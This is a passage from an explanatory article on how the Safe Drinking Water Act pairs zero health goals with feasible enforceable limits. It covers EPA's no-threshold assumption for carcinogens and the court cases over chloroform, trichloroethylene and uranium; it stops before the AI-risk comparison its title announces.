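# Zero health goals and feasible limits in the Safe Drinking Water Act, and whether the design suits catastrophic AI risk

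## How the Safe Drinking Water Act controls a contaminant

The Safe Drinking Water Act, passed by Congress in 1974, is the main US federal law on the quality of tap water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the law and publishes a health goal and an enforceable limit for most contaminants it regulates. A typical example is benzene, an industrial chemical that reaches water from factory discharges, leaking fuel tanks and landfills, and that can cause anaemia and raise the risk of cancer. EPA's table of standards, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, lists a health goal of zero for benzene and an enforceable limit of 5 parts per billion. A town whose water contains 3 parts per billion of benzene therefore complies with the law, even though it doesn't meet the health goal.

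The health goal is called the maximum contaminant level goal (MCLG), and the enforceable limit is called the maximum contaminant level (MCL). According to EPA, the goals are not enforceable, and water systems cannot meet some of them because the agency considers only public health when setting them, not what laboratories can detect or treatment plants can remove.

The goal and the limit are often the same. EPA's table covers 53 organic chemicals outside the PFAS family (a large group of very persistent synthetic chemicals), and when the goal and limit for one of these differ, the goal is nearly always zero. The goal is zero for 23 of them. For 29 of the other 30, the goal equals the limit, as it does for the weedkiller atrazine, at 3 parts per billion. The exception is the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane, which has a goal of 3 parts per billion and a limit of 5.

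EPA states most of its limits in milligrams per litre. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, or a million milligrams, so one milligram per litre is one part per million. A microgram per litre is a thousandth of that, or one part per billion (ppb), and a nanogram per litre is a thousandth of that again, or one part per trillion (ppt). The limit for benzene is 0.005 milligrams per litre, or 5 ppb. The limit for PFOA, one of the PFAS, is 4 ppt, which is 1,250 times lower.

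| Contaminant | Health goal (mg per litre) | Enforceable limit (mg per litre) | The limit in ppb or ppt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | 0.003 | 0.003 | 3 ppb |
| Benzene | zero | 0.005 | 5 ppb |
| Vinyl chloride | zero | 0.002 | 2 ppb |
| PFOA | zero | 0.0000040 | 4 ppt |
| Dioxin | zero | 0.00000003 | 0.03 ppt |

A few contaminants need other units. EPA counts asbestos in fibres per litre and measures some radioactive contaminants in picocuries, a unit of radioactivity.

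### The statutory text

Section 1412(b)(4) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *National drinking water regulations*, sets the rules for both the goal and the limit. Subparagraph (A) requires EPA to set the goal low enough that the contaminant has "no known or anticipated adverse effects" on people's health, and to leave "an adequate margin of safety" below that. Subparagraph (B) requires the limit to be "as close to the maximum contaminant level goal as is feasible". Subparagraph (D) defines "feasible" as "feasible with the use of the best technology, treatment techniques and other means" that EPA finds to be "available (taking cost into consideration)". EPA must examine how the technology performs in the field before making that finding, so a filter that has worked only in a laboratory does not count.

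Congress wrote a test for setting the health goal, and none of these three provisions mentions zero. EPA sets the goal for benzene at zero because it assumes that a carcinogen of this kind has no safe dose. Under the same test, the goal for atrazine is 3 ppb.

EPA can consider cost only through the definition of "feasible", so it can account for expensive treatment when it sets the limit but not when it sets the goal. The words "known or anticipated" require EPA to count harms it expects as well as harms researchers have already demonstrated.

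Each rule must list the technologies that EPA considers feasible for meeting the limit, but EPA may not require a supplier to use any particular one, as long as the supplier meets the 5 ppb limit. Congress allowed three exceptions to this approach. EPA may set a different limit if the treatment itself would increase other health risks from the water. It may set a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify the costs. If measuring the contaminant is not feasible, EPA may replace the numeric limit with a treatment technique, which is a process that the supplier must carry out.

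The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024) describes Congress's two revisions of this part of the Act, in 1986 and 1996. In 1974 Congress told EPA to start with interim limits modelled on the Public Health Service's 1962 standards, then move them as close as feasible to levels that the National Academy of Sciences would recommend on health grounds. These health-based levels were called "recommended maximum contaminant levels". In 1986 Congress, impatient with EPA's pace, ordered rules for 83 contaminants within three years and for 25 more every three years after that. It also provided that recommended levels already published would be treated as "maximum contaminant level goals", the name used today. In 1996 it replaced the quota with a procedure for choosing contaminants by risk, required EPA to compare costs with benefits,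 and allowed it to loosen a limit based on that comparison. EPA had rules for 23 contaminants before the 1986 revision and reached 100 with its PFAS rule of April 2024.

### Who must comply and who enforces

The limits apply to public water systems. The U.S. Code defines these as systems that provide the public with water for human consumption through pipes or other constructed conveyances, and that have at least 15 service connections or regularly serve at least 25 people. They can be publicly or privately owned, so a city department, a private utility and a trailer park with its own well can all qualify. A well that serves a single household is too small to qualify. The limits apply to the water that a system delivers to its users, so the supplier must get benzene down to 5 ppb even when a factory upstream put it there.

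In May 2024 the country had 143,512 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service, which sorts them into three kinds:

- 49,397 community water systems, which serve the same places all year round and supply more than 322 million people;
- 17,194 systems such as schools and factories with their own supply, which serve mostly the same people for more than six months of the year;
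- 76,921 systems such as campgrounds and gas stations, whose users come and go.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum contaminant levels for organic contaminants* (2024) applies the benzene limit to community systems, schools and factories, but not to campgrounds and gas stations, which must meet only the rules on contaminants that pose an immediate danger. The distinction makes sense because benzene's main risk builds up over years of drinking the water.

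The same limit applies to all the systems, though they also vary greatly in size. More than half of community systems serve 500 people or fewer, and together they supply 1.4% of the population that community systems serve. The largest 469 supply 47%.

EPA writes the rules, but the states do most of the enforcing. To take on this role, called "primacy", a state must meet the conditions in the U.S. Code's *State primary enforcement responsibility*. It must adopt drinking water rules "no less stringent" than the federal ones, normally within two years of each new federal rule. It must monitor, inspect, keep records and have a plan for supplying safe water in an emergency. Unless its constitution forbids it, the state must also let its officials fine any system that serves more than 10,000 people, with a maximum of at least $1,000 a day for each violation. A state may set stricter limits. According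 to EPA's *Public Water System Supervision (PWSS) Grant Program*, updated in April 2026, every state and territory has primacy except Wyoming and the District of Columbia, which never asked for it. The Navajo Nation is the only tribe that has it. Elsewhere EPA enforces the rules itself.

### What follows a breach

Suppose a system in a state with primacy delivers water with 8 ppb of benzene without a variance or exemption (formal permission to miss the limit, or to take longer to reach it). Under the U.S. Code, once EPA finds the violation, it must notify the state and the system and offer them appropriate advice and technical help. If the state does not begin enforcement within 30 days of that notice, EPA must either order the system to comply or sue it in federal court.

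The court can order whatever is needed to protect public health, taking into account how long the repair will take and whether other sources of water are available. It can also impose a civil penalty for each day of violation, considering the seriousness of the violation and the number of people at risk. Congress set the maximum at $25,000 a day. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum has been $71,545 since January 2025, as listed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. It was not raised in 2026. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the October price data used in the formula.

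Under the U.S. Code, citizens can also sue in federal district court to enforce the Act's requirements against a water system or to make EPA perform a duty that the Act imposes on it.

The supplier must also tell its customers about violations. If a violation could seriously harm people after a short exposure, the supplier must notify them within 24 hours of learning of it. For other violations, Congress requires written notice within a year at the latest, which can go in a bill, an annual report or a separate mailing. Even without a violation, every community system must send its customers a water quality report at least once a year. If the system has detected a regulated contaminant, the report must give the goal, the limit and the level in the water. In the town with 3 ppb of benzene, the report would list a goal of 0, a limit of 5 ppb and a measured level of 3 ppb.

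A water system can face these penalties and orders for violating the limit, or the treatment technique where EPA has required one, but not for missing the goal.

### From candidate to enforceable limit

EPA must take several steps before any supplier has to remove a contaminant that is not yet regulated. First, every five years, EPA publishes a list of unregulated contaminants that it knows or expects to find in public water systems and that may need a rule. On a similar five-year cycle, it requires the larger systems and a sample of the small ones to test their water for up to 30 unregulated contaminants. The agency uses the results to estimate how often each contaminant occurs nationally and at what levels.

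EPA then makes a regulatory determination, its formal decision whether to regulate a contaminant. It must do this every five years for at least five contaminants on the list. To decide in favour, EPA must find that the contaminant may harm health and that it occurs, or is substantially likely to occur, in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to be a public health concern. The Administrator, who heads the agency, must also conclude that a rule would offer "a meaningful opportunity for health risk reduction", a judgement the law leaves to the Administrator alone. A decision to regulate does not yet oblige any water supplier to do anything. If EPA decides not to regulate, that decision is final, and opponents can challenge it in court.

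Once EPA decides to regulate a contaminant, it has 24 months to propose a rule. The proposal must include both the goal and the limit, with an analysis of the costs and health benefits of the limit and of any alternatives under consideration. The public then comments on the proposal. EPA must issue the final rule, which also includes both the goal and the limit, within 18 months of the proposal, but it can extend this deadline by up to nine months.

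A new limit normally takes effect three years after EPA issues the rule, so that suppliers have time to plan and build. EPA can give all suppliers up to two more years if new equipment or construction requires it, and a state can do the same for an individual system.

If EPA uses all its allotted time but no extensions, six and a half years pass between the decision to regulate and the day the limit becomes binding. With every extension, it takes nine years and three months. The agency can move faster. It decided to regulate PFOA and its close relative PFOS in March 2021, proposed limits in March 2023 and issued the final rule in April 2024, about five months sooner than the ordinary timetable required.

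If EPA consults the federal health authorities and finds an urgent threat to public health, it can issue an interim rule before completing the cost analysis. It must then supply the analysis within three years and reissue or revise the rule within five.

In the final stage, EPA must review each rule at least every six years and revise it where appropriate to reflect new health research, better treatment or better methods of measurement. By 2024 it had finished four rounds of reviews. It chose to revise the rules for four contaminants in the second round, identified eight rules as candidates for revision in the third, and found none that needed changing in the fourth. A revision must follow the same procedure as a new rule, and it must also "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons".

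## Why the goal for carcinogens is zero

Congress told EPA to set the health goal at a level where nobody is known or expected to come to harm. Most poisons have a threshold, a dose low enough that the body can tolerate it or break it down without harm. EPA assumes that carcinogens have no threshold, so any dose above zero carries some risk of cancer. EPA needs this no-threshold assumption to get from Congress's test to a goal of zero.

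The simplest version of the assumption is a straight line:

extra lifetime risk of cancer = slope × dose

A hypothetical chemical with a slope of 2 in a million per ppb would cause two extra cancers among a million people who drank water containing 1 ppb of it all their lives. At 5 ppb, it would cause ten. At 0.1 ppb, it would cause 0.2 per million, or 60 across 300 million people. Adding a tenfold margin of safety would lower the dose to 0.01 ppb and the number of cancers to six, but as long as the slope is above zero, only a dose of zero eliminates the risk.

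A second invented chemical damages the kidneys, but only above 50 ppb. Any goal below 50 ppb prevents the damage, and EPA can add a margin of safety by choosing 5 ppb. The legal test is the same for both chemicals, but it leads to different goals because they affect the body differently.

The goal is zero for any dose-response curve that rises as soon as the dose is above zero, even if the curve isn't a straight line. The slope greatly affects EPA's estimate of the risk that remains at an enforceable limit of 5 ppb, but it doesn't affect the goal.

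Experiments can hardly settle whether a threshold exists. Suppose the true extra risk at some low dose is 1 in 10,000. A laboratory that gives this dose to 50 rats will almost certainly see no extra tumours, just as it would if the dose were harmless. Researchers therefore test high doses and extrapolate to low ones. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1991) that scientists could not demonstrate a threshold for carcinogens, so the agency would assume there was none unless evidence to the contrary appeared.

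### The House report and the 1985 rule

The statutory test doesn't mention zero, but a July 1974 report by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce on its version of the drinking water bill does. The report's opening pages, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/16/74 S433 Safe Drinking Water Act (2)* (1974), describe the recommended levels as "health goals". In a later passage that EPA went on to rely on, the committee wrote that each goal must include a margin of safety "unless there is no safe threshold for a contaminant", in which case EPA should set the goal "at the zero level".

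A committee report helps to explain a law but isn't part of it. This instruction is also conditional, because it applies only to contaminants with no safe threshold, and the committee left EPA to work out which those are. Elsewhere the committee leaned towards caution. It wanted EPA to count harms it could reasonably anticipate, "even though not proved to exist". In a passage that the Environmental Law Reporter (2011) reproduces, it also refused to accept gaps in the data on health, cost and treatment as a reason for delay.

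EPA first set a goal for a carcinogen in 1985. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), a court decision published in the Environmental Law Reporter and discussed below, describes the steps that led to it. In March 1982 EPA announced that it might regulate certain volatile organic compounds, carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily and that industry often uses as solvents. It asked the public whether the goals for the carcinogens among them should be zero or "some finite relative risk level".

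EPA considered three main options for the goal: zero, the lowest level that instruments could detect, and a level at which the calculated risk was negligible. A goal at the detection limit would have fallen whenever instruments improved, regardless of the effect on health. Choosing a negligible risk would have required EPA to decide how many cancers were negligible. For the invented chemical above, a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.5 ppb and would mean 300 cancers among 300 million people. EPA concluded that no goal above zero for a carcinogen met the statutory test. It proposed zero in June 1984 and adopted it in November 1985, in a rule covering eight compounds.

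| Compound | EPA's view of the cancer evidence in 1985 | Health goal by July 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Known or probable carcinogen | Zero |
| Vinyl chloride | Known or probable carcinogen | Zero |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Known or probable carcinogen | Zero |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane | Known or probable carcinogen | Zero |
| Trichloroethylene | Known or probable carcinogen | Zero |
| Vinylidene chloride (1,1-dichloroethylene) | Possible carcinogen | 7 ppb |
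| Para-dichlorobenzene | Not a carcinogen (changed in 1987) | 75 ppb |
| 1,1,1-Trichloroethane | Not a carcinogen | 200 ppb |

The shared goal of zero hides large differences among the five compounds. When EPA announced enforceable limits for the eight compounds in 1987, officials expected them to prevent 32 cancers a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Water Pollution Standards Target Cancer Cases*, vinyl chloride accounted for 29 of these. EPA conceded in 1991 that a goal of zero gives no specific information about a carcinogen's potency.

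### How the evidence decides the goal

EPA sorts contaminants into three categories according to the evidence that they cause cancer when people drink them. The Federal Register describes the scheme as it stood in 1991.

| Category | Evidence of cancer from drinking water | How EPA sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strong | Zero |
| II | Limited | From other health effects, with an extra safety factor of up to 10; failing that, from a calculated cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
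| III | Inadequate or none | From other health effects |

For Category III, EPA starts with the highest dose that caused no harm in a study, or the lowest that did. It divides this dose by an uncertainty factor, usually 10 for good human data, 100 for long-term animal studies and 1,000 for shorter ones. The result is the reference dose, an amount a person can probably take in every day for life without appreciable risk. EPA multiplies it by a body weight of 70 kilograms and divides by 2 litres of water a day. It then allots drinking water a share of the total, generally 20%, because people also take in contaminants from food and air.

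For mercury, EPA started from a dose of 0.32 milligrams per kilogram of body weight that had damaged the kidneys of laboratory animals. Its published figures imply that it divided this dose by an uncertainty factor of about 1,000, which gives a reference dose of 0.00032. Multiplying by 70 and dividing by 2 gives about 0.01 milligrams per litre, and 20% of that gives a goal of 0.002 milligrams per litre, or 2 ppb.

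EPA adapts this method for Category II contaminants. It calculated a goal for vinylidene chloride from the compound's damage to the liver and kidneys, then divided by ten because the compound might also cause cancer, which lowered the goal from 70 ppb to 7 ppb. For asbestos, EPA lacked adequate data on effects other than cancer, so it used the cancer calculation to set a goal of 7 million long fibres per litre.

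The asbestos goal is hard to reconcile with the zero goals. Because EPA was unsure whether swallowed asbestos causes cancer, it accepted a small calculated risk of cancer, an approach it had rejected for benzene. Yet if a chemical has, say, a one in four chance of being a carcinogen with no threshold, some harm is arguably still "anticipated" at every dose. The evidence can strengthen gradually, but the goal jumps from a positive number to zero once EPA decides that the evidence is strong.

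EPA nearly set a goal of zero for para-dichlorobenzene. It had treated the compound as a non-carcinogen in 1985, but the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing programme, then reported kidney tumours in male rats and liver tumours in mice. EPA proposed a goal of zero in April 1987 but had settled on 75 ppb by July. In the final rule, it explained that the kidney tumours probably involved a protein found in male rats but not in female rats, mice or humans, and that scientists disagreed about whether the liver tumours were relevant to people. Eight commenters favoured classing the compound as a possible carcinogen, while two favoured classing it as a probable one.

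How a substance enters the body also matters. EPA classified cadmium as a probable human carcinogen because of lung cancer in people and animals that inhaled it. Animals that swallowed it developed kidney damage but no tumours, so EPA put cadmium in Category III and gave it a goal of 5 ppb. Some commenters thought it more prudent to assume that cadmium in water also causes cancer. EPA replied that the commenters had offered no new evidence.

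The Act covers adverse effects of every kind, so a contaminant can have a zero goal for reasons other than cancer. EPA's table of standards lists zero for lead, which can harm people at low levels, and the campaign group EWG's *In The Drink* reports that EPA has concluded that no exposure to lead is safe. The table also lists zero for disease-causing microbes such as *Giardia*, *Cryptosporidium* and viruses. Because a microbe multiplies inside the person who swallows it, even one can in principle start an infection, so EPA cannot name a number above zero that is certain to be harmless.

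### The lawsuits against the 1985 rule

Industry associations and a chemical company challenged the 1985 goals as too strict, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged one of the goals as too lax. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all the challenges in *NRDC v. EPA* on July 31, 1987.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute argued that EPA had chosen zero only because it mistakenly thought Congress required it, and had never considered whether carcinogens might have a tolerably safe dose. They cited EPA's references to a congressional "mandate" and its use of the House report. Judge Mikva, who wrote the opinion, rejected this argument because the record showed that EPA had invited comments on goals above zero and had written that it "does not believe a threshold for carcinogens exists". EPA had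 used "mandate" to mean its duty to prevent anticipated harm with a margin of safety.

That ruling protected the zero goals but made them depend on EPA's scientific judgement. If Congress itself had ordered zero for every carcinogen, evidence of a safe dose would have made no difference.

The industry groups also relied on the *Benzene* case, a 1980 Supreme Court decision about limits on chemicals in workplaces. The Court had read the Occupational Safety and Health Act to require the government to find a "significant risk" before issuing a safety standard. The groups wanted the same rule for drinking water, which would have stopped EPA from regulating the five carcinogens until it showed that even negligible amounts posed a significant risk. They argued that without such a rule, Congress would have given EPA unlimited discretion, in breach of the Constitution.

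The D.C. Circuit gave two answers. First, the workplace law covers standards "reasonably necessary and appropriate" for safe employment, whereas U.S. Congress' *Safe Drinking Water Act* (1974) covers contaminants that, in the Administrator's judgement, "may have any adverse effect" on health. A contaminant can have some adverse effect without posing a significant risk. Second, Congress had settled the matter in 1986, when it ordered EPA to regulate a list of contaminants that included all eight compounds.

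The second answer mattered more. Because of it, the court said it did not need to decide whether *Benzene* might have applied to the Act before 1986. Judge Williams, in a separate opinion, would have relied on the 1986 list alone. The case is therefore better authority for regulating chemicals that Congress has named than for regulating any chemical with a trace of risk.

### Two solvents with mixed evidence

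The court case over trichloroethylene concerned how much evidence EPA needs to set a goal of zero. At least six studies had tested whether the chemical causes cancer in mice, with conflicting results. A trade association, the Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance, and a manufacturer, Diamond Shamrock Chemicals Company, objected to the doses, the purity of the chemical, and the strains and housing of the mice in the studies that found cancer. EPA gave more weight to two studies in which liver tumours had increased significantly. It identified flaws in the negative studies and noted that scientists do not treat a negative result as necessarily cancelling a positive one. The judges declined to compare the studies themselves. The Environmental Law Reporter records that they asked only whether EPA had weighed the studies rationally, and found that it had.

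NRDC made the opposite complaint about vinylidene chloride. It accepted that the compound was only a possible carcinogen, but argued that EPA must resolve doubt in favour of public health and set the goal at zero. It said EPA was in effect demanding proof that a chemical was more likely than not to cause cancer.

The court agreed that such a demand would probably break the law. It said EPA would struggle to justify leaving a compound unregulated if the evidence showed a 40% probability that it was carcinogenic. But the evidence on vinylidene chloride was much weaker. At least a dozen long-term animal studies had found no cancer, and the two that suggested it had limitations that made them a poor guide to humans. If EPA had to treat every chemical as a carcinogen until someone disproved it, the Administrator would have no judgement left to exercise. The court also saw nothing inconsistent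 in dividing the goal by ten, because evidence too weak to justify a goal of zero could still justify a wider margin of safety.

### The attempt to reopen the question

When EPA proposed more zero goals in 1989, a commenter called Multinational Business Services asked it to switch to levels of negligible risk. The commenter based its case partly on a 1987 D.C. Circuit ruling about the Clean Air Act, which requires "an ample margin of safety". The court had ruled that "safe" does not mean free of risk and that the Act does not force EPA to ban all emissions of a pollutant with no threshold. Multinational Business Services saw no reason why a margin of safety should be stricter for water than for air.

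In the final rule of January 1991, EPA based its reply on the difference between the goal and the limit. The Clean Air Act has no separate goal, so cost and feasibility may affect what counts as safe under it. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, they affect only the limit. EPA even agreed that a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million was safe for an enforceable limit. This is a good defence of a zero goal only because water suppliers don't have to meet that goal.

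In *International Fabricare Institute v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), chemical companies and trade associations challenged the 1991 rule in the D.C. Circuit. One was a dry cleaners' association, which could sue because a lower goal might raise its members' bills for cleaning up polluted sites. The challengers' general argument against the zero goals was that EPA had ignored new evidence of safe doses. This was narrower than the argument in 1987, which was that the Act ruled out such goals.

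The evidence was mainly a three-page letter in *Science*, published in May 1989 by Bruce Ames and Lois Swirsky Gold of the University of California at Berkeley. They argued that low doses of carcinogens appeared to be less hazardous than most scientists thought. The only other evidence was a declaration by another scientist, Gio Batta Gori, on the difficulty of drawing conclusions about people from animal tests.

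The judges were not persuaded by either document. Neither reported a new experiment or a new analysis of existing data, and both acknowledged that the causes of human cancer were still unknown. Much of the letter repeated what Ames had told the California legislature in 1985. EPA had answered only briefly, saying that it would keep its policy as long as the data did not show a safe threshold. The court found that answer sufficient, given that it had upheld the same policy only five years earlier.

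So the challengers had the burden of proof, and they could not meet it with opinion, even from well-qualified scientists. The court did not find that low doses cause cancer, or that Ames and Gold were wrong. It also noted that EPA had promised to keep looking for levels with "little or no meaning in terms of cancer risk" and to reconsider its zero goals if it found them. In 2000, the same court ruled against EPA for setting a zero goal for chloroform despite the agency's own evidence of a threshold.

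## The chloroform case and goals above zero

Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes and to protect the water on its way through the pipes. The chlorine also reacts with organic matter dissolved in the water, and this reaction produces most of the chloroform in drinking water, according to LSU Law's teaching note *What does the "best available science" mean for EPA standard setting?* The reaction also produces three related compounds, and EPA sets one enforceable limit for all four together, under the name "total trihalomethanes".

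Whether the goal for chloroform should be zero depends on how the chemical causes cancer. Some carcinogens damage DNA directly. One damaged cell may be enough to start a tumour, so a smaller dose makes cancer less likely but never rules it out. The no-threshold assumption suits these chemicals well.

Chloroform appears to cause cancer by killing cells. A large enough dose kills cells in the liver or kidneys, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. If the dose continues, so does the rapid division, and each division is another chance for a copying error that could lead to cancer. A dose too low to kill cells doesn't cause the extra divisions or the cancers that could follow. A goal low enough to prevent the cell damage therefore prevents these cancers too.

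### From zero to 300 ppb and back

EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in July 1994, relying on a 1985 study in which male rats that drank more chloroform developed more kidney tumours. Nobody yet knew how the chemical caused the tumours, so EPA defaulted to the no-threshold assumption.

Researchers published more than 30 toxicological studies of chloroform over the next four years. In 1996 Congress amended the Act to require EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science" whenever it bases an action on science. Congress gave EPA until November 1998 to finish its rule on disinfection byproducts.

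In 1997 the International Life Sciences Institute, with EPA as co-sponsor, convened ten scientists from universities, industry and government to review the evidence. They concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain range of doses and unlikely to do so below it. EPA agreed in March 1998. Based on cancer risk alone, it calculated a goal of 600 ppb, 1,000 times lower than the highest safe dose implied by the animal studies. Because chloroform can harm the liver at still lower doses, EPA proposed a goal of 300 ppb.

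EPA (1998) put the goal back at zero in its final rule that December. It described the science behind a threshold as "well founded" but wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, and hold more public discussion before departing from a long-standing policy.

Some commenters had opposed a goal above zero on scientific grounds, arguing that the evidence on DNA damage was mixed, that EPA had ignored human data, and that chloroform occurs in water alongside other chemicals that do cause mutations. EPA rejected these objections, which left it with little scientific reason for choosing zero. Other commenters found it illogical to set a goal of 300 ppb for chloroform when the limit for all four trihalomethanes together was 80 ppb. The two numbers are compatible, though, because two of the other three compounds had goals of zero and could justify a low limit for the group.

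### Calculating a goal above zero

For a carcinogen with a threshold, EPA calculates the goal in the same way as it did for mercury.

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006) gives the inputs for the 70 ppb goal the agency finally adopted. The table shows the calculation, then repeats it with the larger share EPA had assumed in March 1998. The last column covers trichloroacetic acid, another byproduct of chlorination, for which the 2006 rule set a new goal.

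| Step | Chloroform, 80% from water | Chloroform, 20% from water | Trichloroacetic acid, 20% from water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference dose (mg per kg per day) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Multiply by 70 kg (mg per day) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Divide by 2 litres (mg per litre) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Multiply by the share from water | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Divide by 10 for possible cancer risk | Not applied | Not applied | 0.021 |
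| Goal after rounding | 300 ppb (proposed in 1998) | 70 ppb (adopted in 2006) | 20 ppb (adopted in 2006) |

The difference between 300 and 70 ppb comes from the share of the safe daily dose that EPA allotted to drinking water, not from chloroform's toxicity. EPA first assumed that people get 80% of their chloroform by drinking water. Comments and newer data then suggested that people also breathe it in and absorb it through the skin, and that frequent swimmers may take in a large amount at the pool. These other exposures leave less of that dose for drinking water. EPA had no precise figure for drinking water's share, so it used the usual 20%.

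EPA divided the goal for trichloroacetic acid by an extra factor of ten but did not do the same for chloroform, even though it had stronger evidence that chloroform causes cancer. It knew enough about chloroform to conclude that preventing cell damage would prevent cancer. Trichloroacetic acid causes liver tumours in mice but not in rats. EPA could not tell how it causes them, so it lowered the goal tenfold to cover that uncertainty.

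### EPA's five defences

The Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade association of chlorine producers, broadly supported the 1998 rule but objected to the zero goal, according to Water Online's *Chlorine Group Takes Issue with New EPA Rules* (1998). The Council and the Chemical Manufacturers Association challenged the goal in the D.C. Circuit. They accepted the no-threshold assumption as a starting point and argued only that EPA had found good reason to set it aside for chloroform. They could cite EPA's own findings, whereas in 1992 the industry had brought the same court a letter and a declaration.

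During the case, EPA asked the court to send the rule back for reconsideration while leaving the zero goal in force, and the court refused. On February 11, 2000, the day of the oral argument, EPA released the Science Advisory Board's draft report, which supported a threshold approach. Most reviewers saw little evidence that DNA damage contributed to the tumours, though some thought it might. EPA then stopped defending the goal and asked the court to cancel it. The judges decided to rule on the merits anyway, partly because EPA had not said it would replace zero with a higher number.

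Judge Williams, writing for the court in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (March 31, 2000), considered five defences.

EPA argued that a goal above zero would set a precedent and greatly change how it regulated chloroform. Williams answered that only the result would be new. Congress's test for the goal had not changed, and EPA's proposed cancer guidelines already provided for dropping the linear assumption when the evidence on how a chemical works was good enough.

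The agency also said that it could not finish consulting the Science Advisory Board before the November 1998 deadline. The court did not object to the consultation, but ruled that EPA could not act against its own findings in the meantime. Later evidence might contradict any finding, so if that possibility were a good excuse, EPA could always use it.

Third, EPA argued that it was still deciding between a share of 80% and 20%. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that a goal based on the science would fall between 70 and 300 ppb. The court said this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 ppb, the lowest number in the range, but could not justify a number outside it.

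EPA also argued that the goal had no practical effect, since the limit for trihalomethanes would be 80 ppb whatever the goal was. The court disagreed, because a zero goal could raise the cost of cleaning up polluted sites. It added that EPA could not disregard its own science even if the goal had no effect.

Last, EPA argued that its March 1998 findings were not its "ultimate conclusions" and that the zero goal was only an interim decision. Williams dismissed these distinctions as "semantic somersaults". Congress had applied the duty to every agency action based on science, whether interim or final, and "available" evidence meant the evidence that existed when EPA made the rule.

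The decision established that a goal of zero is a scientific finding that must meet a legal test. EPA may assume that a carcinogen has no threshold when it lacks good evidence of one, but it cannot keep a zero goal as a precaution once its own evidence points to a threshold. None of the five defences relied on the "adequate margin of safety" that Congress requires, so the court did not decide whether EPA could have justified zero that way. That argument would have been hard to win because EPA had already included a thousandfold margin when it calculated 600 ppb.

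EPA deleted the zero goal in May 2000, in *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000). Chloroform then had no health goal until January 2006, when EPA set one of 70 ppb. The limit for total trihalomethanes stayed at 80 ppb throughout. EPA kept the zero goals for bromoform and bromodichloromethane, two other trihalomethanes, because the evidence of a threshold concerned only chloroform.

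### Why the zero goal for uranium survived

Three years after the chloroform ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied the same duty to radioactive contaminants and sided with EPA. In *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), a city, a mining association and others challenged EPA's December 2000 standards. They argued that the best available science did not support the no-threshold model, which EPA had used to set a goal of zero for uranium and to estimate the risks of radium.

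On radium, the challengers relied on studies of workers who painted watch dials in the early twentieth century and swallowed radium when they shaped their brushes with their mouths. Among these workers, the risk of bone cancer seemed to rise with the square of the dose. If so, a tenth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk, which may be too small to notice but is still above zero. Even if the challengers were right about this relationship, their evidence would have been a better argument for a looser limit than for a goal above zero.

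EPA replied that nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed, and that too few of them had received low doses for a small risk to show up. It preferred the data on survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, a much larger group with better-known doses and decades of medical follow-up. Their rates of most cancers rose in a straight line with dose in the intermediate to high range. EPA justified extending the line down to zero by citing laboratory studies, which showed that a single track of radiation through a cell's nucleus can cause DNA damage that the cell fails to repair.

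The challengers pointed out that the bombs had mostly irradiated people from outside, while radium in drinking water acts from inside the body. The court found that EPA's model had a rational relationship to the data, without trying to settle which data were better.

The evidence on uranium was weaker. A 1999 review by the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry had found no evidence linking uranium to cancer in people. EPA reasoned that uranium emits ionising radiation, which damages DNA, and that it might cause too few cancers for studies to detect. The challengers asked why EPA had not given uranium a goal above zero, as it had for asbestos. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged slightly more direct evidence against asbestos than against natural uranium, but it accepted the goal of zero for uranium because other radioactive substances were known to cause cancer in the same way.

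The court distinguished the chloroform case because EPA had concluded there that chloroform had a threshold and still set the goal at zero, whereas for uranium it maintained that there was no threshold and gave reasons. The two decisions leave EPA considerable freedom, since judges will hold it to a threshold it has found but are reluctant to find one themselves. They may also discourage research. EPA co-sponsored the panel whose findings undermined its chloroform rule, and an agency that wants to keep a zero goal might hesitate to sponsor such work again.

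### Challenges to the assumption in 2025 and 2026

The main recent challenge to EPA's no-threshold assumption concerns formaldehyde, which the agency is assessing under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law on industrial chemicals. ProPublica reports that EPA adopted the linear approach almost 40 years ago for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, and counts formaldehyde among them. In its January 2025 risk evaluation, EPA used a cancer risk estimate from its programme for assessing chemical toxicity, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS).

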